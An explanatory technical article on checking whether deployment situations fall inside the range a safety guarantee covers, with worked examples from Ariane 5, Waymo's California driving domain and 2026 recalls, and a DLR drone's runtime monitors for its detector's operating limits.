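# Checking whether a deployment situation falls inside the range a safety guarantee covers

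## What a safety guarantee covers and how a check can go wrong

A safety guarantee is a claim, backed by proof, statistics or testing, that a system will stay within stated limits of harm or error if certain assumptions hold. Engineers make such claims about rocket software, driverless cars, medical image classifiers and, more recently, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. The range of a guarantee is the set of situations in which its assumptions hold. Anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee in a particular situation has to find out whether it falls inside that range. A membership check is any procedure that decides this, for one situation or a stream of them.

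On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, a guarantee that held for its predecessor, Ariane 4, did not apply. The units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement ran practically the same software as on Ariane 4. One instruction converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which fails if the number exceeds 32,767. Engineers had searched the code for operations that might fail this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different early trajectory with much more horizontal speed, and about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number exceeded the limit. Both units shut down, the engine nozzles swung to their extreme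 position, and the rocket broke up.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification, which was the main reason nobody tested the units against it. A ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault. The specification also did not state the limits that came with the chosen code. The Board wanted to make such a "declaration of limitation" mandatory for every mission-critical device. The remedies in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, include running real trajectories through the units' electronics.

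### From the model to the world

The Ariane engineers had reasoned soundly about one flight, and the rocket flew another. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this gap an exact form by splitting the word "guarantee" in two. An abstract guarantee, written $\hat{G}$, is a property of a model $m$ together with the material behind it, $x$, such as training data or calibration logs. A theorem or a computation can establish it without anyone touching a machine. An operational guarantee, $G$, is a falsifiable statement about a real system $w$ in a real environment $e$. An assumption $A$ is a condition on all four together, and it serves as the "bridge" between what someone has proved and what the deployed system does:

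$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The sign $\models$ means "satisfies", and $u$ stands for the set $(w, e, m, x)$. If the model has the property, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system has the property too. For Ariane 5, $m$ was the engineers' model of how the velocity-related number behaves, $\hat{G}$ was the claim that the conversion never overflows, and $A$ was the condition that the number stays as small in a real flight as it does in the model. The new trajectory made $A$ false, so $\hat{G}$ was still true of the model but implied nothing about the rocket.

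The implication runs only one way, so a system outside the range may still behave well. A somewhat slower Ariane 5, for example, could have exceeded every Ariane 4 velocity and still kept the number below 32,767. But outside the range, the operator no longer has the guarantee as a reason for confidence. A membership check therefore tests whether $A$ holds, not whether the system is about to fail.

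A check can only test assumptions that somebody wrote down. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software senses and steers something physical) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels they gave to assumptions, 53.8 percent concerned the model itself and 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Perception assumptions were especially scarce under safety claims, where a missed obstacle would do the most damage. Li and colleagues caution that papers leave things out for lack of space, so practice may be better than the literature suggests.

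### Four ways to write down a range

The most familiar kind of range is a list of named conditions, such as road type, weather or altitude. For vehicles and aircraft, engineers call this list an operational design domain (ODD). *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that looks for stop signs, with "public streets in Germany" as its range. A GPS reading can show whether the car has crossed into France, but not whether Germany has redesigned its stop signs, which would also take the component outside the conditions it was tested in. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly ties a statistical certificate to a stated operating envelope, and leaves a separate detector to flag inputs from outside it while the system runs.

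A range can also be the distribution that a sample came from, meaning the mix of cases and how often each occurs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that judge whether text is safe. The certificate doesn't restrict content, so the mix may include jailbreak attempts, which are prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules. It does not cover a change in the mix, such as a tenfold rise in jailbreak attempts.

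Certified robustness defines its range as closeness to one particular input. Tiny alterations to a picture can flip a classifier's answer, and a certificate promises that no alteration smaller than some radius $r$ will do so. The picture sits at the centre of a ball, and the ball is the range. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a common recipe, randomized smoothing. The certifier adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to the picture 100,000 times, has the classifier label every copy, and takes a cautious lower estimate $p$ of the share that gets the commonest label, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. If $p$ is above one half, the radius is

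$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$ the radius comes to about 1.16. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.02 uses up nearly all of it.

This range is defined exactly, but an operator who has only the picture that arrived cannot tell whether it lies within 1.16 of the picture the camera would have delivered without interference. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Position*. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is right or that the input is unaltered, since an altered picture can also receive a certificate. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every picture with a fixed score of 0.75, which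 would certify everything and be useless. The usual distance measures are also unlikely to capture changes such as rotating or shifting a picture.

Finally, a guarantee may rest on facts about the set-up. A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context, might include the premise that the machine running an AI agent has no internet access. One wrong network setting makes that premise false, though the agent's inputs may look the same as before. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) includes such facts in the certificate, which it defines as a lower bound on reliability, a set of assumptions and a scope. The scope specifies the mix of missions, the model versions and how the components connect. Upgrading a model therefore requires a new certificate, even if every mission stays the same.

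### One situation or a stream of them

A single drive can break the rule "only in Germany", and one reading from the right instrument is enough to detect it. Whether inputs still follow a given distribution, however, is a property of the whole stream of inputs. Suppose that 5 percent of the images behind a guarantee show roads at night. One night image is then unremarkable. Five in a row, if each is an independent draw, would turn up about once in 3.2 million tries, so the operator should suspect that something has changed, even if the fifth image is no different from the first.

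Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the data behind the guarantee and the data that the system meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the move from day to night as an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays fixed. A stop sign looks different in the dark, but the correct label is still "stop sign". If the authorities changed what the sign meant, the relation would change, and this could be discovered only with new labels. Many statistical guarantees require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new data together leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. This is a somewhat weaker condition than identical, independent draws.

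Engineers want to check each input as it arrives, and much research goes into detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike anything in the training or calibration data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the task as a hypothesis test on one sample. The null hypothesis is that the input $x$ came from the known distribution $P$. The detector computes a score $\phi(x)$ and rejects the hypothesis if the score falls below a threshold. Such a test can flag an unusual input, but it cannot show that an input that passes came from $P$, because the same input may also occur under another distribution. When the two distributions overlap, error-free detection is impossible in general, a known result that *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) takes as its starting point.

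An OOD input can also fall within the named conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the domain but outside what the model has learned, and a GPS check would not flag it.

Even the point at which data count as out of distribution (OOD) is a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 percent. It is unclear whether the pictures at 80.4 percent are OOD, because the classifier still labels four in five of them correctly. The least ambiguous definition the researchers could find calls a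 set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on that set falls below a threshold fixed beforehand. They note that under this definition, OOD describes a set of images and has no meaning for an individual one.

A check on a whole set of situations can give a graded answer. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first divide a vehicle's possible states into small regions and estimate, for each region, an interval for how often the camera system makes each size of error. A program then computes the lowest probability of a safe run that these intervals allow. To judge a new environment, they collect new runs there and calculate the probability that its true error rates fall inside the old intervals. The result is that, with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. Regions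 with few new runs lowered the overall confidence so much that they reported the median across regions instead. This is workable, but a new environment could differ badly in a minority of regions and still get a good median.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

A check that decides case by case can make two mistakes. It can accept a situation that is outside the range (false acceptance) or reject one that is inside it (false rejection). After a rejection, the system goes to its fallback, which may be to stop, hand over to a person or switch to a simpler controller.

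In a hypothetical set of 10,000 situations, 100 lie outside the range. The check catches 90 percent of those and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the other 9,900. The system fails in 0.1 percent of situations inside the range and in 20 percent of those outside it. We assume for now that the fallback never fails.

| | Inside the range | Outside the range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
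| Rejected | 198 | 90 | 288 |
| Accepted | 9,702 | 10 | 9,712 |
| Expected failures without the check | 9.9 | 20 | 29.9 |
| Expected failures with the check | 9.7 | 2 | 11.7 |

The check lowers expected failures from about 30 to about 12, but it also rejects 198 situations needlessly, and fewer than one in three of its rejections is correct. This trade-off gets worse as outside situations get rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 situations are outside the range, the same check rejects about 209, 9 of them correctly, and lowers expected failures from 12 to 10. An operator who sees 200 false alarms for every 9 correct ones will be tempted to loosen the threshold.

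How much harm the false rejections do depends on the fallback. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, hold that for critical systems "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not", and they build monitors that avoid overstating confidence. Guérin and colleagues note that every valid input a monitor discards makes the system less available. False alarms are also safe only if the fallback is. If the fallback in the example failed in a little over 6 percent of the 288 cases, the 18 added failures would cancel the whole gain.

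A check can detect a problem and still trigger a bad response, as happened on Ariane 5. The processor detected that a number was too large, and its specification then required it to shut down because the designers were planning for random hardware faults, where switching to a second unit makes sense. But the second unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The Inquiry Board thought the computers could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes a gentler design. At every decision, the controller rechecks which of its certified safety margins still qualify and uses the smallest of them. If none qualifies, it uses the widest margin available.

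Of the 12 failures that remain in the example, nearly 10 happen inside the range, so a better membership check would not catch them. Guérin and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where every test image came from. They tested it with two classifiers on 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most runs, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, and it rejected many that the classifier had labelled correctly. They conclude that a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates, should aim to detect the model's errors directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes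 doing this by discarding a prediction when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

The weakest figure in the example is the 90 percent. An operator can measure the rate of false rejections by running the check on the in-range data behind the guarantee, but nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the range. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using advanced detectors but find it questionable to give them credit in a safety calculation. They do give credit to a GPS check in their stop-sign example, where the component is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2 percent of cases. They estimate that 0.05 percent of uses fall outside the range and assume that all of these fail, since they have no way to test them, which leaves 0.15 percent for failures inside. If half of the outside cases are drives abroad and GPS catches 99 percent of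 those drives, the allowance inside rises to about 0.17 percent. If we apply the same strict rules to the table, counting every outside situation as a failure and giving the detector no credit, the 12 expected failures become about 110.

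## Driverless taxis and the road conditions they are approved for

Engineers first developed the operational design domain for cars, and aviation engineers later borrowed it. The standard definition comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. J3016 defines the domain as the operating conditions that a particular system is built to drive in, including limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features.

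The domain matters most at level 4, where the system does all the driving and no human has to be ready to take over, but only inside the domain. A level 5 system would have no such limits. If a level 4 car leaves its domain or breaks down, it has to bring itself to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in a place where a crash is less likely than if the trip continued.

### Turning a list into a check

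Under J3016, the manufacturer chooses which conditions to list. A British specification, BSI PAS 1883 (2020), provides a common vocabulary for these conditions, and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) keeps its three main categories. Scenery covers road types, junctions, the state of the road surface and temporary structures such as road works. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust and smoke, light, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the car's own speed.

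Before a program can test such a list, engineers have to turn each attribute into a variable with a stated set of allowed values. "No heavy rain" becomes a limit in millimetres per hour, and "city streets and freeways" becomes a set of road classes in a digital map. The whole list is then one logical condition. A hypothetical taxi service might write its domain $D$ as

$$D = \{\, s : \text{road}(s) \in \{\text{street}, \text{freeway}\} \,\wedge\, \text{rain}(s) < 8 \,\wedge\, \text{works}(s) = \text{no} \,\}$$

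where $s$ is the situation on the road and $\wedge$ means "and". A situation is inside the domain only if all three parts are true.

The car has to estimate $s$ from a map, a weather service, its sensors and perhaps a list of planned road closures. It then checks whether this estimate, $\hat{s}$, lies in $D$. Using an estimate makes little difference for the type of road, since the map is nearly always right. For road works, the check is only as reliable as the software that recognises cones and signs, and that software is part of the driving system whose limits the check is meant to enforce.

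Someone also has to decide how to treat conditions that the list doesn't mention. Under a permissive reading, a condition is covered unless the list excludes it, while under a restrictive reading it is covered only if the list includes it. If the hypothetical service deleted the part about road works, every work zone would be covered under the permissive reading and none under the restrictive one.

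### The domain that California approved

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The CPUC (2025) described the DMV's procedure in a ruling on an application from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The manufacturer proposes the domain in its application to the DMV, which issues a permit for that domain if it is satisfied that the cars are safe. The manufacturer must file an amended application before making certain changes, such as expanding the service area.

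Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), which the company filed with the CPUC in January, reproduces the domain that the DMV approved on November 21, 2025. The table compares this domain with some of the attributes in PAS 1883.

| Attribute in PAS 1883 | Waymo's approved domain in California |
|---|---|
| Road type | All types, including freeways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Light | All times of day and night |
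| Rain | All rain |
| Snow or ice on the road | No driverless operation if widespread |
| Flooded road | Not named |
| Road works | Not named |
| Police and other special vehicles | Not named |

Waymo's only firm exclusions are driving outside the service area, which a map defines exactly, and widespread snow or ice. Waymo gives no depth or percentage for "widespread", so a program would need a further definition to apply that exclusion.

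Within this outer boundary, Waymo keeps a narrower one that it can change at will. The company reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, in certain weather or "around certain road features", and can do so without amending its application. It tightened these restrictions several times in 2026, once within a day of an incident, while the approved domain stayed the same. The CPUC accepted an updated passenger safety plan on August 14, 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), but Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), of the same date, still lists November 21, 2025, as the date of the DMV's latest approval.

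Waymo riders cannot choose a destination outside the service area, and the routing software does not plan a route that leaves it. The car can also detect changes in relevant conditions and adjust, for instance by slowing in heavy rain or fog. If it meets conditions outside the domain, such as widespread snow, it is designed to stop safely. The geographic check takes place before the trip begins, while the other checks depend on what the sensors detect along the way.

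### Flood water

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water was too deep to cross. The car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down without stopping when they detected such water.

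On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions in which its cars were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. It limited where and when the cars could run through weather-related controls and map changes while it worked on a final remedy.

This replaces a difficult check with an easier one. If a flood-prone road is closed to the fleet whenever heavy rain is likely, nobody has to judge the depth of water through a camera. The rule produces many false rejections, since most of those roads will be passable most of the time. A burst water main on a dry day would not trigger the weather controls, and the car would then depend on the behaviour that failed in April. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, places the fault in the automated driving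 system (ADS), and narrowing the conditions in which the cars may drive does not repair it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. The closures were planned, so advance information could have kept the cars away even if their cameras missed the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve awareness of closures.

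Despite those measures, on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, its safety board decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

The software update that followed improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This last change is useful because a car can respond before the evidence is good enough for a firm decision. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed its remote staff to assist more when a car entered a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless vehicle had the update.

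Closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight between October 1 and November 6, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 6 the company released another update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the same recall.

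The state acted on two incidents in particular. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the DMV's account of them. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 6, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. The recall also describes an incident with three cars, but dates it November 9. The November 5 and November 9 incidents may be separate, in which case the first is presumably among the eight. If they are the same incident, one of the dates is wrong, and the November 6 update may not have failed in the way the recall suggests.

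On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. A spokesman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

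Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19 it filed a new recall for closed lanes, covering all 4,488 driverless vehicles. Rivers reports that as of November 30 Waymo had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

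Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) attributes the recall to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is hidden, so a check that uses only the current camera image can miss a condition that is still in force. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on November 6.

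### Three kinds of failure

A domain check can fail in three ways. The domain $D$ may include situations the car cannot handle safely, in which case the list of approved conditions should be narrower. The car may fail to detect that it has left the domain, so that $s$ is outside $D$ while $\hat{s}$ is still inside, in which case it needs better sensing. Or the car may detect the problem but respond wrongly, for example by driving on when it should stop, in which case it needs a better fallback.

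In the flood incident, the car's main failure was its response to water it had detected. Waymo's description of the defect also concerns what a car does after detection. The approved domain was also too wide, at least in Waymo's later judgment, since the company went on to exclude "additional operating conditions" it had previously allowed.

Phoenix is the clearest case of failed perception, since Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area incidents in May, Waymo says the driving system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is a wrong response rather than a failure of perception, since the system may have registered the cones and still steered between them to avoid something else. Waymo does not give a count for each cause, so nobody outside the company can tell how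 much it would have helped to improve cone detection alone.

The defect behind the November recall also involved both recognition and response. Wilkins quotes a description of it as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Public accounts of the traffic break do not establish whether the car failed to identify the patrol vehicles' purpose or identified it and tried to pass anyway.

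All of this assumes that a closed lane is outside the domain. If it was inside, the cars in California stayed within their domain but drove badly, and the state had approved them for conditions they couldn't handle.

Waymo's statement of its approved domain does not settle whether work zones were inside it, though much of the statement suggests they were. It includes "all roadway types" and names freeways, where road works are common. California's legal definition of a domain, which Waymo quotes in the same document, allows for "other domain constraints", and Waymo listed none for construction. In the June recall, Waymo treated the incidents as defects in recognition and priorities and did not suggest that the cars had left their domain. The DMV's public explanation of the ban cited a hazard and "deficiencies" but did not accuse Waymo of driving outside its approved conditions.

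On the other hand, the statement covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing", and a lane closed off by cones is not accessible to a taxi. Waymo also designs its cars to obey traffic law, which would keep them out of closed lanes even if the domain included them. The most natural reading is probably that the domain included freeways with road works, as long as the car stayed in the open lanes, and that nobody had considered closed lanes as a separate condition. This reading applies only to California, because the Phoenix incidents fell under Arizona's rules.

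PAS 1883 has entries for road works and flooded roads. A manufacturer required to fill in every entry would have had to write "inside" or "outside" next to both, and the regulator could then have asked for evidence. For closures, it could have asked how the car recognises one and what it does next if the answer was "outside", or for test results if the answer was "inside".

The ban removes the ambiguity on freeways by excluding all of them. A car can use a map to check whether a road is a freeway, which is far easier than checking whether a lane is closed. But the ban also excludes all the freeway miles that the cars would have driven without trouble. Work zones on city streets remain ambiguous, since the ban does not apply there and the approved domain does not mention them.

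### What a good average can show

Waymo responded to the ban by citing its safety record. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and the company also reported none for the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. Waymo also claims an 82 percent reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers over its "rider-only" miles, those without a human driver in the car. Potter presents this figure alongside the DMV's complaints in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

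This is strong evidence about the usual mix of driving. It is an average over that mix, however, and a rare condition hardly affects it. If a share $q$ of all miles falls in the rare condition, the overall crash rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1$$

where $r_0$ is the rate in ordinary driving and $r_1$ the rate in the rare condition. When $q$ is tiny, $r_1$ can be enormous without changing $r$ much.

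An analyst who sees only a driverless fleet's average crash rate may be unable to tell whether the cars are safe in closed construction lanes or extremely dangerous there. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have 1,080 crashes, and a driverless fleet with an 82 percent lower rate would have about 194. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 is in a closed construction lane, where the driverless cars crash at a thousand times the human average. Those 2,700 miles would add about 11 crashes, raising the total to about 205 and lowering the reduction from 82 to 81 percent.

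Waymo explains in a footnote to its January filing that its public comparison used human crash rates for surface streets. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and the hazards differ. Waymo also opened freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, so its safety record covers a shorter period of freeway rides than of surface-street rides.

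A large fleet encounters rare conditions often. Waymo was already providing more than 450,000 trips a week in January, so something that happens once in 100,000 trips would happen four or five times a week. The incidents also came in groups, with five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake at the same cones, whereas we can infer little about the next human driver from one who misses a closure through inattention. A statistical analysis that treats every mile as an independent trial would therefore overstate the evidence for such a fleet's safety.

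None of the eleven entries into closed lanes covered by the November recall ended in a collision, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. If each entry had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision, all eleven would still avoid one about once in 20 times, so the record cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a risk of nearly one in four per entry. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the entries happened together, which makes them fewer than eleven independent trials.

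More miles of ordinary driving would do little to narrow it. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but it has given no timeline. Potter reports that the agency wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can gather some of that evidence on the road, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It would need 299 independent encounters without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in a hundred. Any software change that affects how the car handles closures would cast doubt on whether earlier encounters still count as evidence, and Waymo changed that software in June and again in November.

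## A landing camera that checks its operating limits in flight

A drone's altitude and speed are easier to check than a closed freeway lane, because instruments other than its camera can measure them. In October 2022 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a drone that monitored such limits while a neural network looked for people on a landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the results.

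The drone stood in for an air taxi, which must not land while anyone is on the pad. The drone's detector, a compact version of the network YOLOv7, draws a box around each person it finds and can process up to 15 images a second. DLR trained it on a public collection of aerial photographs and on images from earlier flights. The test used mannequins instead of people so that the drone never had to fly over anyone.

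### Two domains for one aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions engineers designed the whole system for, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions they designed the machine-learning component for. The drone could fly safely in many places where its detector was unreliable.

| Condition | Operational domain (aircraft) | ODD (detector) |
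|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | Up to 45° | Up to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping geofences on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate entry |

Each limit in the right-hand column helps keep the camera's images suitable for the detector. A person seen from too high up covers too few pixels, and the image blurs at high speed. The camera points straight down but tilts with the drone when it accelerates or brakes, which changes a person's outline in the image. The geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, kept the drone over plain airfield surfaces and away from trees, streets and houses, which would have made detection harder.

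DLR set these values using the available training data and engineering judgment. The speed limit, for instance, is the top of the range in which the team regularly flies. Early tests in that range gave clear images, but nobody had found that the detector fails at 11 m/s.

Because of the altitude limit, the detector is outside its ODD for the last 20 m of every landing. It has to confirm that the pad is clear before then, and a pilot or another sensor would have to notice anyone who walked onto it later.

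### Checking the flight conditions

The monitor for altitude, speed and angle compares each measurement with its two limits. Altitude takes an extra step because satellite positioning measures height from a mathematical model of the Earth's shape rather than from the ground. The program looks up the terrain height at the drone's position on an elevation map and subtracts it, so any error in the map affects the altitude check.

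In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues generate these checks automatically from a structured description of the same drone's ODD. Their program turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. It can also add warning limits, such as 25 and 45 m, to alert the pilot before the drone leaves its ODD.

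A person still has to match each condition to a sensor reading. The drone's log gives altitude in millimetres above sea level, but the ODD gives it in metres above the ground. In the paper's example, the limits of 20 and 50 m become 200 and 230 m, which fits a ground elevation of 180 m. Without that correction, the monitor would reject every image. The researchers ran the generated checks on recorded flight logs and found an altitude violation. They warn that no single sensor measures conditions such as cloudiness or an urban setting. If a sensor is missing or fails, nobody can establish that the drone is inside its ODD, so the researchers conclude that the detector cannot be used safely.

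### Checking the picture

A drone hovering at 40 m with its camera level can still take a useless picture. DLR therefore added a second monitor, which computes four properties of every image and scales each to between 0 and 1. The team chose these properties after interviewing experts on machine perception.

Brightness is the average grey value, and saturation is the average strength of colour, which haze tends to reduce. Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the 256 possible grey levels:

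$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$. Entropy can be at most 8, so the program divides it by 8. DLR uses entropy as an imperfect stand-in for contrast. A picture that is half black and half white has extreme contrast but scores only 0.125. The fourth property is the share of pixels that lie on an edge. The program applies a filter that responds where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and counts the pixels where the response is at least 25 on a scale up to 255.

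Fixed limits on these numbers remove very dark or very blurred pictures. To check whether a picture resembles the training data, the team also calculates each property for every training image and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results. They then choose a cutoff in the tail of each curve, beyond which there were too few training images to trust the detector. Under the simplest rule, the monitor rejects a picture if any property lies beyond its cutoff.

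This rule misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. To catch those, the DLR team uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture lies from the average training picture while allowing for the way the properties vary together:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The vector $x$ holds the picture's properties and $\mu$ holds their averages over the training images. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each property varies and how strongly each pair moves together. With a single property, $D$ is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With two, it depends on those numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and on the correlation $\rho$:

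$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose that entropy averages 0.70 in the training images with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the edge share averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Detailed scenes score high on both, so let the correlation be 0.8. We can compare two invented pictures:

| | Entropy | Edge share | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
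| Picture A | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Picture B | 0.76 | 0.18 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.7 |

Each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so a rule applied to one property at a time would probably pass both pictures. Picture A is a detailed scene like many in the training set. Picture B has a wide spread of greys but few edges, a combination that blur could produce, and its distance is three times picture A's.

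The monitor then needs a cutoff. If the two properties followed a joint normal distribution, a share $e^{-c^2/2}$ of the training images would lie beyond distance $c$. A cutoff of 3.03 would reject 1 percent of them, accept picture A and reject picture B. Real image properties fit this distribution only roughly. A lower cutoff should improve the detector's results on the remaining pictures, but leaves the pilot without a detection more often. In the flight-test paper, Torens and colleagues give no value for the cutoff and no results for the Mahalanobis distance.

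### Handing over to something simpler

A component called the safety switch combines the two monitors and treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if the flight conditions are inside the ODD and the picture resembles the training data. The design includes a warning light for the pilot and a count of filtered images over the previous 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the video and can look for people without the detector's help. DLR had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights did not test an automatic response to a failed check.

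The layout follows a design called runtime assurance, which the standard ASTM F3269 describes for aircraft. A complex function, such as a neural network, performs the task, although engineers cannot fully verify it in advance. A monitor checks the function, and if a value crosses a preset threshold, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function. The safety argument can then rest mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, as long as the switch acts early enough for the recovery to work. The standard applies the monitor to the complex function's outputs, and DLR extended monitoring to the inputs.

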